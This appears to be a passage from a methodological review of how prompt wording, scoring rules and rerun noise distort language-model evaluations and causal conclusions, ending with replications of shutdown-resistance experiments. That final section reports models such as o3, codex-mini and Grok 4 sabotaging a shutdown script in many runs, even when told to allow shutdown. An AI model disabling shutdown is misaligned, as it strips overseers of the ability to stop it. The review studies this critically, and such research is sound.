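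Hua and colleagues used 12 templates for each benchmark, written with GPT-4o's help by paraphrasing the original prompts. The multiple-choice templates differed in instruction wording, option labels and requested answer form. Where a benchmark had a conventional scoring rule, they applied it, using probability ranking for multiple choice and text matching for NarrativeQA and MATH. They then scored all six benchmarks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and judged whether the response matched the answer.

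On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when answers were scored by probability ranking, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, it was 0.005. (The paper gives 0.17 as the range of the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 0.017.) The ranking of the models also varied less between templates with the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns. The last column comes from a separate human check of one model per benchmark.

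| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model as judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | None available | 0.81 | 88% |

For the human check, three students judged the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, for a total of 10,800 judgments. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67.

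A fixed scoring rule can also work well. The conventional scoring for MATH, which simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equivalent, was already as stable as the judge. Scoring affects results for older models too. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Hua and colleagues infer that the large sensitivity in earlier work was mainly an artifact of evaluation.

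### What the judge did not make stable

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Gemma-2's answers received the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions. It got the other 48% right in some formats and wrong in others, and brittle text matching cannot explain this because human readers judged the answers. Hua and colleagues present the figures as evidence that templates matter little. Agreement between pairs of templates was fairly high (a kappa of 0.67), and one deviating template is enough to break agreement across all 12. But their main measure, the standard deviation of average accuracy, cannot detect changes on individual questions that go in opposite directions and cancel out.

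The average rank correlation for GPQA Diamond was only 0.50 for the four open models. It rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues included the three commercial models, probably because those scored well above the others in any format. A high rank correlation may only mean that a strong group of models consistently outscores a weak one.

All six benchmarks have right answers, so the judge only has to compare a response with a reference. When an experiment measures a disposition, such as deferring to a user or refusing a request, there is no reference answer and the judge has to interpret the response. An item may also have no clearly preferred answer, so a change in format can more easily change the model's behavior. Stable accuracy on ARC-Challenge is therefore weak evidence that a measured rate of deference is stable.

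The format of the judge's own prompt can also affect scores. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) therefore rewords the judge's prompt separately from the prompt that elicits the response, to distinguish effects on the judge from effects on the model under study. Hua and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge, and most results barely changed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, however, the standard deviation was 0.020 with Gemini as the judge and 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini.

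In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models 880 items, each under two wordings of the same instruction. They also repeated the prompts unchanged to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself. When judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points more than repetition did. The extra loss was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Merging the five ratings into high and low reduced the loss for coherence to 7.4 points, so a yes-or-no judgment is a safer outcome measure than a fine scale.

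None of these tasks gives the judge a reference answer, so the results do not refute Hua and colleagues. But they show that replacing a pattern with a judge can introduce new format effects when the judgment is less clear-cut.

### Why later studies find more sensitivity

Much of the apparent conflict between Romanou and colleagues' results and those of Hua and colleagues disappears when one compares similar changes. Both groups used paraphrases by GPT-4o, which reduced accuracy only slightly for most of Romanou and colleagues' models. The large losses came from garbled words and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test. Romanou and colleagues also reported the most damaging change of each kind, while a standard deviation over 12 templates describes typical variation. Scoring errors cannot explain all the losses Romanou and colleagues found, since some of the models' programs failed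 to run.

The two studies also use different models and scoring rules, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing was larger but imprecisely measured, so it may be an exception to Hua and colleagues' conclusion.

Wording can matter more in tasks without a right answer. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched the web and recommended products. It ran each of 50 prompts 30 times unchanged as a baseline, and found that results were less reproducible across paraphrases than across these repeats. A paraphrase may change the search query and therefore the pages the model reads, so a small change in wording can have a large effect.

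### Repeated runs as a baseline

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable token every time, but it does not guarantee identical responses. Commercial services process requests in batches on parallel hardware, which can change the rounding errors. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one is chosen, and the responses diverge from that point on.

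*WatchPoint* (2026) compared two configurations on coding tasks. They shared the same model and differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have scored the same. But at temperature zero, the first attempt passed in one configuration and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). If the second configuration had also used a different format, a researcher could easily have attributed these differences to the format.

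Repeating each prompt unchanged shows how much disagreement to expect without any change in format. Let p_k be the probability that an item produces outcome k in format f, and q_k the probability in format g. Two runs in different formats disagree with probability 1 − Σ p_k q_k. Two runs in the same format disagree with probability 1 − Σ p_k² for f and 1 − Σ q_k² for g. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

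excess disagreement = ½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

The excess of disagreement between formats over disagreement within a format is zero if format makes no difference to the probabilities. Suppose a model answers an item correctly in 90% of runs in format f and 70% in format g. A run in f and a run in g will disagree 34% of the time, but two runs in the same format will disagree 30% of the time on average, so the excess is only 4 points and most of the apparent flips are chance. Format changes accuracy by 20 points, however, so the excess is useful for detecting an effect but a poor measure of its size. Averaging many runs of the item in each format estimates the 20-point difference directly.

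*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) applied this subtraction to GPT-4.1 as a judge of 500 fixed pairs of responses. Rerunning the default instructions at temperature zero moved the average score by about one point but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) for 21.2% of the pairs. New criteria that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, an excess of 6.7 points over the reruns. Asking for the verdict without reasoning changed 41.6%, an excess of 28.2 points, mostly because the judge declared many more ties. That version also dropped other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

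Items near a tie were the least stable. A plain rerun changed the outcome for 43.4% of the pairs that the default judge had scored as exactly even, and for about 5% of those with the widest margins. Format probably also matters most for items near a tie, which fits the many changed verdicts on GPQA Diamond's very hard questions.

Even with many repeats, it is hard to tell a format effect from chance on close items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two wordings of a judge's prompt led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, with 20 runs for each wording. When a judge's verdicts are almost evenly split, two sets of 20 runs can have different majorities by chance. One wording also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a paraphrase.

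A noisy baseline can hide a format effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge through a direct connection and through an agent harness, software that here submitted items in batches of 50. On coherence ratings, the judge's agreement with itself on the unchanged prompt was 99.8% with the direct connection and 68.4% in the harness. The apparent loss from rewording was also smaller in the harness, 12.4 points instead of 20.6, because the judge's answers already varied without rewording, not because it was more robust. The researchers therefore did not interpret results where self-agreement was below 90%.

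Even a difference clearly larger than the variation between reruns may not be due to the treatment. Yang and colleagues found that some edits to medical prompts changed the answers more than resampling did, but no more than a harmless paraphrase did.

### Variation within and between prompts on a creative task

Sampling matters more in open-ended tasks, where many responses are acceptable. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each prompt on each model. They divided the variance in two outcomes among its sources:

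| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Runs of the same prompt on the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For the number of ideas, the variance between runs was eight times the variance between prompts. Averaging over n runs per prompt divides the between-run variance by n, so about eight runs per prompt are needed just to make the two equal. Researchers who ran each prompt only once would have attributed much of this noise to the prompts.

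However, the 36.4% for originality came mostly from prompts that asked for something different, so it is not a format effect. These prompts told the model, for example, that it was the most creative person on the planet or that it should avoid generic ideas. Four other prompts made minor changes to the baseline (a paraphrase, a different order of information, spelling errors, and a ban on titles and colons), and their originality scores were about the same as the baseline's. The ban on titles and colons did reduce the number of ideas, so a format change can affect one outcome without affecting another.

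Haase and colleagues tested only one object, and their percentages depend on the ten prompts they chose. Without the creative instructions, prompts would have accounted for a much smaller share. Their automatic originality score also tended to be higher for longer ideas (correlation 0.35), so a format that lengthens responses could raise the score without making the ideas more original.

### When the pass standard decides the result

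A researcher who runs each question repeatedly must also decide what counts as success on it. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, at temperature zero. They used three separate thresholds for passing a question, which required the model to be right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51.

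Whether format seemed to matter depended on the passing standard. Removing the instruction on how to word the answer lowered the pass rate under the 100% standard by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o-mini. Under the 51% standard, the rates moved by only 1.5 points, in opposite directions, and neither change was statistically significant. The omission seems to have made correct answers less consistent without changing which answer was most common. A parser that occasionally failed on free-form answers would produce the same pattern, because one parsing error in 100 runs is enough to fail the 100% standard but hardly affects a majority.

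Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o scored 61 points higher on one question with one opening and 63 points higher on another question with the other opening, but the overall pass rates did not differ significantly. The researchers listed the largest differences among 198 questions without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the smaller differences on the list may be due to chance. With 100 runs per condition, differences of 60 points are far too large to be due to chance.

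The claim that neither model significantly beat random guessing under the 100% standard needs more caution. The comparison uses a guessing rate of 25%, which is right for a single attempt at a four-option question. A model that guessed afresh each time would almost never get a question right 100 times in a row, so the comparison understates what the models could do.

### A short diagnostic procedure

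A researcher who finds different results in two formats can check the causes in order of cost:

1. Read several dozen responses from each format, preferably without knowing which format produced them, and write down the answer each one gives. Look for refusals, unfinished responses and correct answers in unexpected wording.
2. Rescore all the saved responses with a second rule of a different kind, such as a model judge in place of pattern matching. If the difference disappears, inspect the responses on which the rules disagree to find out which one failed. A judge needs its own check against human labels, with responses from both formats.
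3. Rerun every prompt unchanged, with the same settings and model version. Mix the formats together in time so that a change in the service affects them equally. Each format needs its own repeats: in Yorke's experiment, the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on the judge's instructions.
4. Compare the formats with the reruns, both on the overall average and item by item. If the averages match but individual items differ by more than their reruns do, format has changed the model's behavior in ways that cancel out.

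## How format can make a causal conclusion wrong

A format effect that passes these checks is real, but it may still do no harm to a causal conclusion. If a format raises the measured behavior by the same amount in the treated and untreated prompts, the rise disappears when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The conclusion is at risk in three other situations:

- The treated and untreated prompts differ in format as well as treatment, so the measured effect has two possible causes.
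- Both conditions share a format and the effect is real, but it would be smaller, absent or reversed in another format.
- The treatment changes what the model assumes about things the prompt doesn't mention, so the conditions differ in more than the treatment.

### Why an equal format effect cancels

Suppose that a score is the sum of a baseline b, a treatment effect t and a contribution c(f) from the format. Then

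Y(treated, f) − Y(untreated, f) = (b + t + c(f)) − (b + c(f)) = t

and the size of c(f) makes no difference. This is why replacing letters with numbers in the oxygen experiment could add 15 points to both conditions and leave the treatment effect at 20.

Perkowski (2025) worked out similar logic for "digital twins", which are language models that simulate particular people. As *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) presents the argument, the model's answer for a person equals that person's true answer plus a personal bias that is the same in both conditions, a bias from the condition's own prompt, and random noise. Subtracting one condition's answers from the other's removes the personal bias, but any difference between the two prompt biases stays in the estimate. For the estimate to be unbiased, any interaction between the personal and prompt biases must also average to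 zero over the population. Format acts like the personal bias when both conditions share it and like the prompt bias when only one condition has it.

Whether a format effect is equal in both conditions also depends on the units. Suppose a format adds 2 to the log-odds of the behavior, log(p / (1 − p)), in both conditions. Rates of 10% and 30% become 45% and 76%, so the difference grows from 20 to 31 points. With a scoring rule that misses half of all instances of the behavior, the original rates would be recorded as 5% and 15%, and the difference would shrink to 10 points. In both cases, the treatment effect keeps its direction but changes in size when measured in percentage points.

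### When the format changes along with the treatment

Adding the sentence "I think the answer is oxygen" to a multiple-choice prompt states an opinion, but it also mentions oxygen, makes the prompt longer and separates the question from its options. A neutral control sentence of the same length in the same place, such as "Many hospital tanks contain pure oxygen", makes the same three changes without stating an opinion. Suppose the model picks oxygen in 10% of runs without an extra sentence, 22% with the neutral one and 30% with the opinion. Without the neutral condition, a researcher would attribute the whole 20-point increase to the opinion, when 12 of those points came from adding a sentence about oxygen.

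Testing more formats would not correct this mistake. If every treated prompt contains the extra sentence and no untreated prompt does, the difference between the two groups has the same two possible causes, even when averaged over a hundred formats.

In his review of psychological research on language models, Lin lists other differences that can accompany a treatment, including syntax, language, the system prompt and the position of information. In one of his examples, Li and Qi (2025) wrote their prompts in Chinese for simulated Chinese participants and in English for simulated Americans. Any difference between the groups could be due to the cultural identity or to the language. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed all four combinations of identity and language.

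Sometimes the wording of a prompt is the treatment. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the exact text of every condition because the length, order and position of the words may themselves influence the model. It limits its findings to the wordings it tested.

Yang and colleagues measured how much of an apparent effect could come from making any edit to the text. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 14.9% therefore can't show that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

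A fair comparison needs a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the treatment does. On one question, whether the patient could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of a model's answers and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influence models' medical advice. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with paraphrases of matched size, and the treatment had a larger effect than the paraphrase in only 5 of 120 tests. None of the five involved gender, and all of them involved "colorful" language, with exclamations and words like "really", on the smaller of two Llama models.

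These tests mostly measure whether the treatment changes more answers than a paraphrase does, but a treatment can have an effect even if it doesn't. Two edits might each change 14% of answers, one in random directions and the other always towards less care. Yang and colleagues therefore also used a regression that accounts for direction. They asked models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the subject's gender, in either direction, changed only 0.7 percentage points more of Qwen3-32B's answers than a paraphrase did. But in the regression, a swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average.

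The medical advice experiment had only 100 cases, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Paraphrases may also alter the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too demanding. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as meaning that they could not distinguish the treatment from a paraphrase, not that the treatment has no effect.

### When the effect depends on the format

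The figures in this table are invented. A researcher measures how often a model shows a behavior in three equivalent prompt formats, with 1,000 runs per condition in each format.

| Format | Untreated | Treated | Treatment effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | +20 points | 1.7 points |
| B | 25% | 25% | 0 points | 1.9 points |
| C | 40% | 30% | −10 points | 2.1 points |
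| Mean | 25% | 28.3% | +3.3 points | |

The standard error describes how much an estimate would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment in the same format. For format A it is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1000) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points. A researcher who used only format A would find an effect more than 11 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.6 to 23.4 points. The interval is correct for format A, but the mean effect over the three formats is 3.3 points, far outside it. Another researcher who used only format C could report, with an effect nearly five standard errors from zero, that the treatment reduces the behavior.

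With 100,000 runs per condition, the standard error for format A would fall to 0.17 points, but it still wouldn't account for differences between formats. A standard error that accounted for those differences would be several times larger than 1.7 points.

The reversal occurs because the untreated rate varies from 10% to 40% across formats, while the treated rate stays between 25% and 30%. The treatment makes the model behave in much the same way in every format, so whether it raises or lowers the rate depends on the untreated rate in that format. An explicit instruction could plausibly have this effect.

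The mean of 3.3 points gives each format equal weight. If 80% of the prompts in the researcher's population resembled format A and 10% resembled each of the others, the mean effect would be 15 points.

Such an interaction does not always appear in real experiments. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of how well models infer implied meanings, has three wordings of each prompt. Wording did not significantly change the effect of the test language (p = 0.75) or of the model's origin (p = 0.36). It had a small effect on accuracy, about 1.5 points with prompts for step-by-step reasoning and 0.26 points with plain prompts. High p-values do not prove that an interaction is absent, but the analysis shows that researchers can test for one by using several wordings.

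*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) scores simulated participants by how well they reproduce established findings about people. Rewording the participant's prompt in two other ways, while keeping the same information, changed the score by up to 13.3 percentage points. Switching between four designs of simulated participant changed it more than rewording did in every comparison. Because the score is based on experimental findings rather than correct answers, this is closer to evidence about treatment effects than most measurements of format sensitivity.

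A change in format can also reverse an effect. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg (2025) on moral dilemmas, in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A preference for saving the larger group is a treatment effect because it is the effect of the number of lives on the choice.

### When the treatment changes what the model assumes

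A prompt that describes a shopper and a price usually doesn't mention what the shopper paid last time. The model's answer may still depend on an implicit assumption about that past price, and the assumption may change with the price in the prompt. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) demonstrated this problem using demand curves, which show how the share of people who buy a product varies with its price.

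They chose 40 grocery and household products from Walmart's website and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20%. They told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer in a grocery store, named the product and its price, and asked whether it would buy the product. They collected 50 responses for each product at each price.

Gui and Toubia also put similar questions to 1,000 people, recruited to represent the US population, and excluded nine who failed attention checks. Each person judged all 40 products at random prices. Fewer people bought a product as its price rose. The model's demand curve was an inverted U, so at low prices a price increase made the model more likely to buy. The shape remained without the price of zero, which might have confused the model.

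To find out why, they used separate prompts to ask the model to guess three facts that the original prompt had left out: the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the product expired. All three guesses rose with the stated price. Such facts do go together in real shops, because a shop that charges more for one brand tends to charge more for its rivals, but an experiment on price should hold them fixed. If a higher price also implies a more expensive shop, the product may not look like a worse deal.

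These guesses came from separate prompts, so they don't prove that the same assumptions determined the model's decisions to buy. If they did, stating the missing facts should help. When Gui and Toubia described 500 simulated customers per product by age, income and other characteristics, the demand curve became more realistic, but not fully so. They then added the price of a rival brand, $8.26, to a prompt about Coca-Cola. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice what a rival costs, but the prompt had made it prominent. Gui and Toubia use the term *focalism* for this undue weight on whatever the prompt mentions.

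Adding more facts to the prompt can therefore make predictions less accurate. In a further test against the choices of real people, the average error in the predicted probability of buying was 0.225 when the prompt gave 14 demographic facts. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money reduced the error to 0.097, but it rose to 0.193 as the list grew to 30 facts.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The price is $8. Do you buy?" can mean either what customers do when the price happens to be $8, or what they would do if an experimenter set it to $8. With Y for the purchase and D for the price, causal inference writes these as P(Y | D) and P(Y | do(D)). They generally differ because a price the shop chose, unlike a random one, carries information about the shop. No model can answer both questions correctly from the same prompt when their correct answers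 differ. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show which question a given model answers, or that a model will answer correctly once the prompt is clear.

Their remedy is *unblinding*, which means telling the model about the experimental design. In the new prompt, they tell it that the price is random within a certain range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomization. The error fell for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini it fell from 0.532 to 0.397, so the predicted probability of buying was still wrong by about 40 percentage points on average.

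Unblinding also helped after further training. When Gui and Toubia trained and tested models on the survey without revealing the design, the best one had an error of 0.134. Revealing the design in both training and testing reduced the error to 0.113. When they mixed in irrelevant records of Amazon purchases, the error was 0.233 without the design and 0.120 with it.

However, the test of unblinding is itself confounded by format. The original prompt casts the model as a customer. The new prompt casts it as an expert predicting customers' behavior and also gives the range of prices. The middle of that range is the regular price, so the model could use the range to judge what is expensive. Either change might have improved the predictions even without the information about randomization. Testing a prompt with the expert role and the price range, but no mention of randomization, would separate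 the effect of these changes from the effect of that information. Lin adds that describing the experiment may alter the psychological process the researcher wants to simulate.

The problem extends beyond prices. In one experiment in *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had simulated users with a stated age and sex discuss a book or film with an AI agent. The treatment was whether the agent was told to be positive or negative about it. In another experiment, the treatment was a leading statement before a survey question. The researchers then asked the simulated users about characteristics that neither treatment could change in a real person, such as race and citizenship. Epidemiologists call these *negative control outcomes*. If they differ between treatment groups, the groups were not comparable.

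Let A be the treatment, L the facts the prompt states about the user, and X all of the user's characteristics. An experiment with real people averages the results over P(X | L), which is the same in both conditions. The simulated experiment averages them over P(X | A, L), which can change with the treatment. The conditions may then contain different kinds of people, as in a study where participants chose their own treatment.

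The negative controls differed between conditions for most of the six models, although two smaller ones showed very little difference in the film experiment. Chance produces some difference in finite samples, so a value above zero does not prove a shift. Stronger evidence is that the difference often shrank, and the estimated treatment effect stabilized, as Lin and colleagues added facts to the users' descriptions. Adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the groups less alike in several models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the treatment and outcome made them more alike.

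A treatment can have similar side effects when the model isn't playing a human. Telling the model that no one is watching may also suggest that the scenario is fictional or a test. If the model then breaks a rule more often, the lack of observation may not be the reason.

### Whether random assignment settles the matter

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, accept that changing one fact in a prompt can change a model's assumptions about others, but they deny that this undermines the experiment. The researcher assigns the prompts at random, so any systematic difference in the responses is caused by the difference between the prompts. They see the problem as whether the result generalizes to settings where the unstated facts are different. Experiments with people have the same problem, because people also guess at what a question leaves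 out.

A hiring experiment illustrates this. A model must choose between two dishwashers, one with a year's experience who asks for $12 to $17 an hour and one with no experience who asks for $13. In the treated condition, a minimum wage raises any lower request to $15. Across 43 models, the minimum wage raised the chosen worker's pay by $1.31 an hour when the prompt didn't mention a typical wage, and by $1.98 when it gave $12 as typical. It raised the chosen worker's experience by about one month with the first prompt and about three months with the second.

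Horton and colleagues suggest that without a typical wage in the prompt, the model infers one from the workers' requests, as a human manager probably would. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because naming a typical wage might also have made pay more prominent, as naming a rival's price did for Coca-Cola. The minimum wage increased pay in both versions, but this was to be expected because it raised the lower requests and the model had to hire someone.

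Their argument is correct for claims about how the model responds to a text. Random assignment is enough to show that writing "$8" instead of "$5" in a certain prompt changes the model's answers. The model's assumptions about rival products are then part of how the change affects those answers. Random assignment is also enough for many studies of a model's own behavior, as long as they describe the treatment as a change in the text.

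Gui and Toubia want to know the effect of price when rival prices and past purchases are held constant. The experiment doesn't estimate that effect even for the model, product and wording it uses, so the conclusion can be wrong even if no one generalizes it. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a flaw in the comparison itself.

The analogy with people also has a limit. A shopper who sees a high price may guess that rivals are expensive too, but the price can't change what she paid last week, and a conversation about a film can't change her race. A simulated person has no past except what the prompt states and the model fills in, so these details can change with the prompt. The survey is further evidence against the analogy, because its respondents had similarly little information and whatever they guessed did not produce an inverted U.

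Claims about people need human data in any case, as Horton and colleagues agree. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) reports an application in which a model's raw predictions recovered only 39% of a treatment effect on people. Calibration against human outcomes closed the gap, but researchers generally can't verify such a correction for a new treatment without collecting human outcomes for it. Simulated people who look realistic aren't enough either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared realism and accuracy on the same simulated individuals and found that the two diverged.

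### Four types of validity

The disagreement is partly about terms that social scientists use to classify errors in causal reasoning. Lin applies four types of validity from social science to language models. The table gives an example of how a prompt experiment can fail on each.

| Type of validity | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Did the treatment cause the difference? | The treated prompts are also longer. |
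| External | Does the effect hold in other settings? | The effect disappears when numbers replace the option letters. |
| Construct | Do the treatment and score represent what the conclusion names? | "Everyone agrees with X" makes agreement more probable as a continuation of the text, without creating social pressure. |
| Statistical conclusion | Does the analysis support the conclusion? | The researcher tries dozens of formats and reports the one with a significant result. |

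When a model fills in facts the prompt leaves out, Lin calls this a threat to internal validity, while Horton and colleagues call it a threat to external validity. It also counts as a threat to construct validity, because a higher number in the prompt doesn't represent a higher price with everything else equal. The label matters less than stating which facts the conclusion assumes are constant.

An experiment can have one type of validity and lack another. In the invented example, format A gives an internally valid estimate of 20 points that doesn't hold in formats B and C. If the researcher tried all three formats and published only A, the analysis would also be misleading, even though every number in it was correct.

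Horton and colleagues call this kind of selection "prompt hacking" and recommend publishing the code and repeating the experiment with many variations of the prompt. They did so for a survey question about whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages, had GPT-4 write ten versions with other products or events, and had it write ten more meant to produce different answers.

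### What each kind of claim needs

A single case can show that a behavior is possible, even if the behavior is absent in other formats, as long as the scoring is correct, the behavior recurs in fresh runs and the prompt doesn't simply ask for it. Results from format A alone would show that the model can produce the behavior. They would also show that the treatment can make it more common, if the treated and untreated prompts differ in nothing else. They would not show that the behavior or the treatment's effect is typical.

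A researcher who claims that a treatment has an effect on average needs to sample formats from a stated prompt population and test treated and untreated prompts in each. Three formats are too few when effects vary as much as they do in the example. A fourth format with an effect of +20 points would raise the mean from 3.3 to 7.5, and one with an effect of −20 would lower it to −2.5.

Before claiming that one model exceeds another, a researcher should test both on the same sample of formats and check that their order is stable across those formats. Suppose a second model has a treatment effect of 4 points in all three formats. Its mean effect is slightly larger than the first model's 3.3, but in format A the first model's effect is five times as large. The researcher should then report how often each model has the larger effect, as well as the two means. Sclar and colleagues found that changing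 the format can reverse comparisons between real models, often with statistically significant results in both directions.

The claim that a behavior does not occur is the hardest to support, because one counterexample refutes it. If 5% of formats trigger the behavior, a random sample of 60 will miss all of them about 5% of the time, and a system with millions of users will receive such prompts every day. The researcher has to look for the worst case, for example by repeatedly modifying the formats that come closest to producing the behavior. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high by chance, so she should measure the format that produced it again with fresh runs. If the search finds nothing, that supports the claim only to the extent that the search could have found the behavior.

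The claim that a treatment has no effect can also be wrong because of format. An experiment run only in format B would give a precise estimate of zero for a treatment that adds 20 points in format A. A mean effect near zero across formats doesn't prove the claim either, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel.

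## Behavioral and safety findings tested under other wordings

Researchers have used different prompts to repeat several prominent experiments on models' dispositions, such as resisting shutdown or giving malicious advice. The results are harder to interpret than a drop in accuracy because these behaviors have no correct answer to score against, and a new wording may change the task rather than just rephrase it.

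### Shutdown resistance

In July 2025, the AI safety organization Palisade Research published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, which tested whether models let people turn them off. The models solved easy math problems in a command-line environment. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. A model could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or disable the shutdown script and carry on. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs.

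Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Grok 3 never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Critics objected that the prompt gave conflicting orders, since a model that lets the computer shut down can't finish the problems. Palisade responded with four clearer prompts. The first told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished. The second stated this as a numbered condition on the task. The third added emphasis ("YOU MUST"), and the fourth also said the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the script. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs even when told to allow shutdown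 with the task unfinished.

Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" in the prompt reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Moving the instruction to the system prompt made sabotage more frequent, even though OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message. A warning that the model would "never run again" substantially raised resistance in every model Palisade tested with it.

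Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that unclear priorities explained the behavior. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each prompt in a similar environment. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next task after the warning, which triggered the shutdown.

| What the prompt said about shutdown | Runs that complied |
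|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, and the model should keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

The 93% in the first row includes runs in which Gemini did not sabotage the shutdown. The stricter rule behind that figure also counted attempts to submit answers early, save results or read the scripts, which were frequent. It even counted some runs in which Gemini took no action because it thought that this was how to accept the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so a model that read the scripts and then complied would have passed.

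The prompt in the third row therefore both settled which instruction had priority and explained how to comply. Testing each change alone would show how much it contributed. o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs with either of the clearest prompts. That result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6% (the upper 95% limit), and Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that more runs might turn up some resistance.

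They also removed the conflict without clarifying the instructions, by asking for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller number with one. This suggests a further explanation for the original result, which is that Gemini may have been trying to solve a puzzle about a shutdown script rather than to preserve itself.

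A one-week replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, used Palisade's code and scoring rule with o4-mini. With Palisade's prompt, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs (95% interval 8% to 22%), compared with the 23.4% Palisade had reported for the same model and condition. With prompts modeled on DeepMind's, it never resisted. The replication changed the system prompt, the user prompt and the framing of the questions all at once, so it confirms that the changes together stop the resistance but doesn't isolate the effect of the clarification.

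Palisade's later paper, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), tested 13 models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user prompt to allow shutdown lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% with an explanation that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% with an instruction giving shutdown priority over all other instructions.

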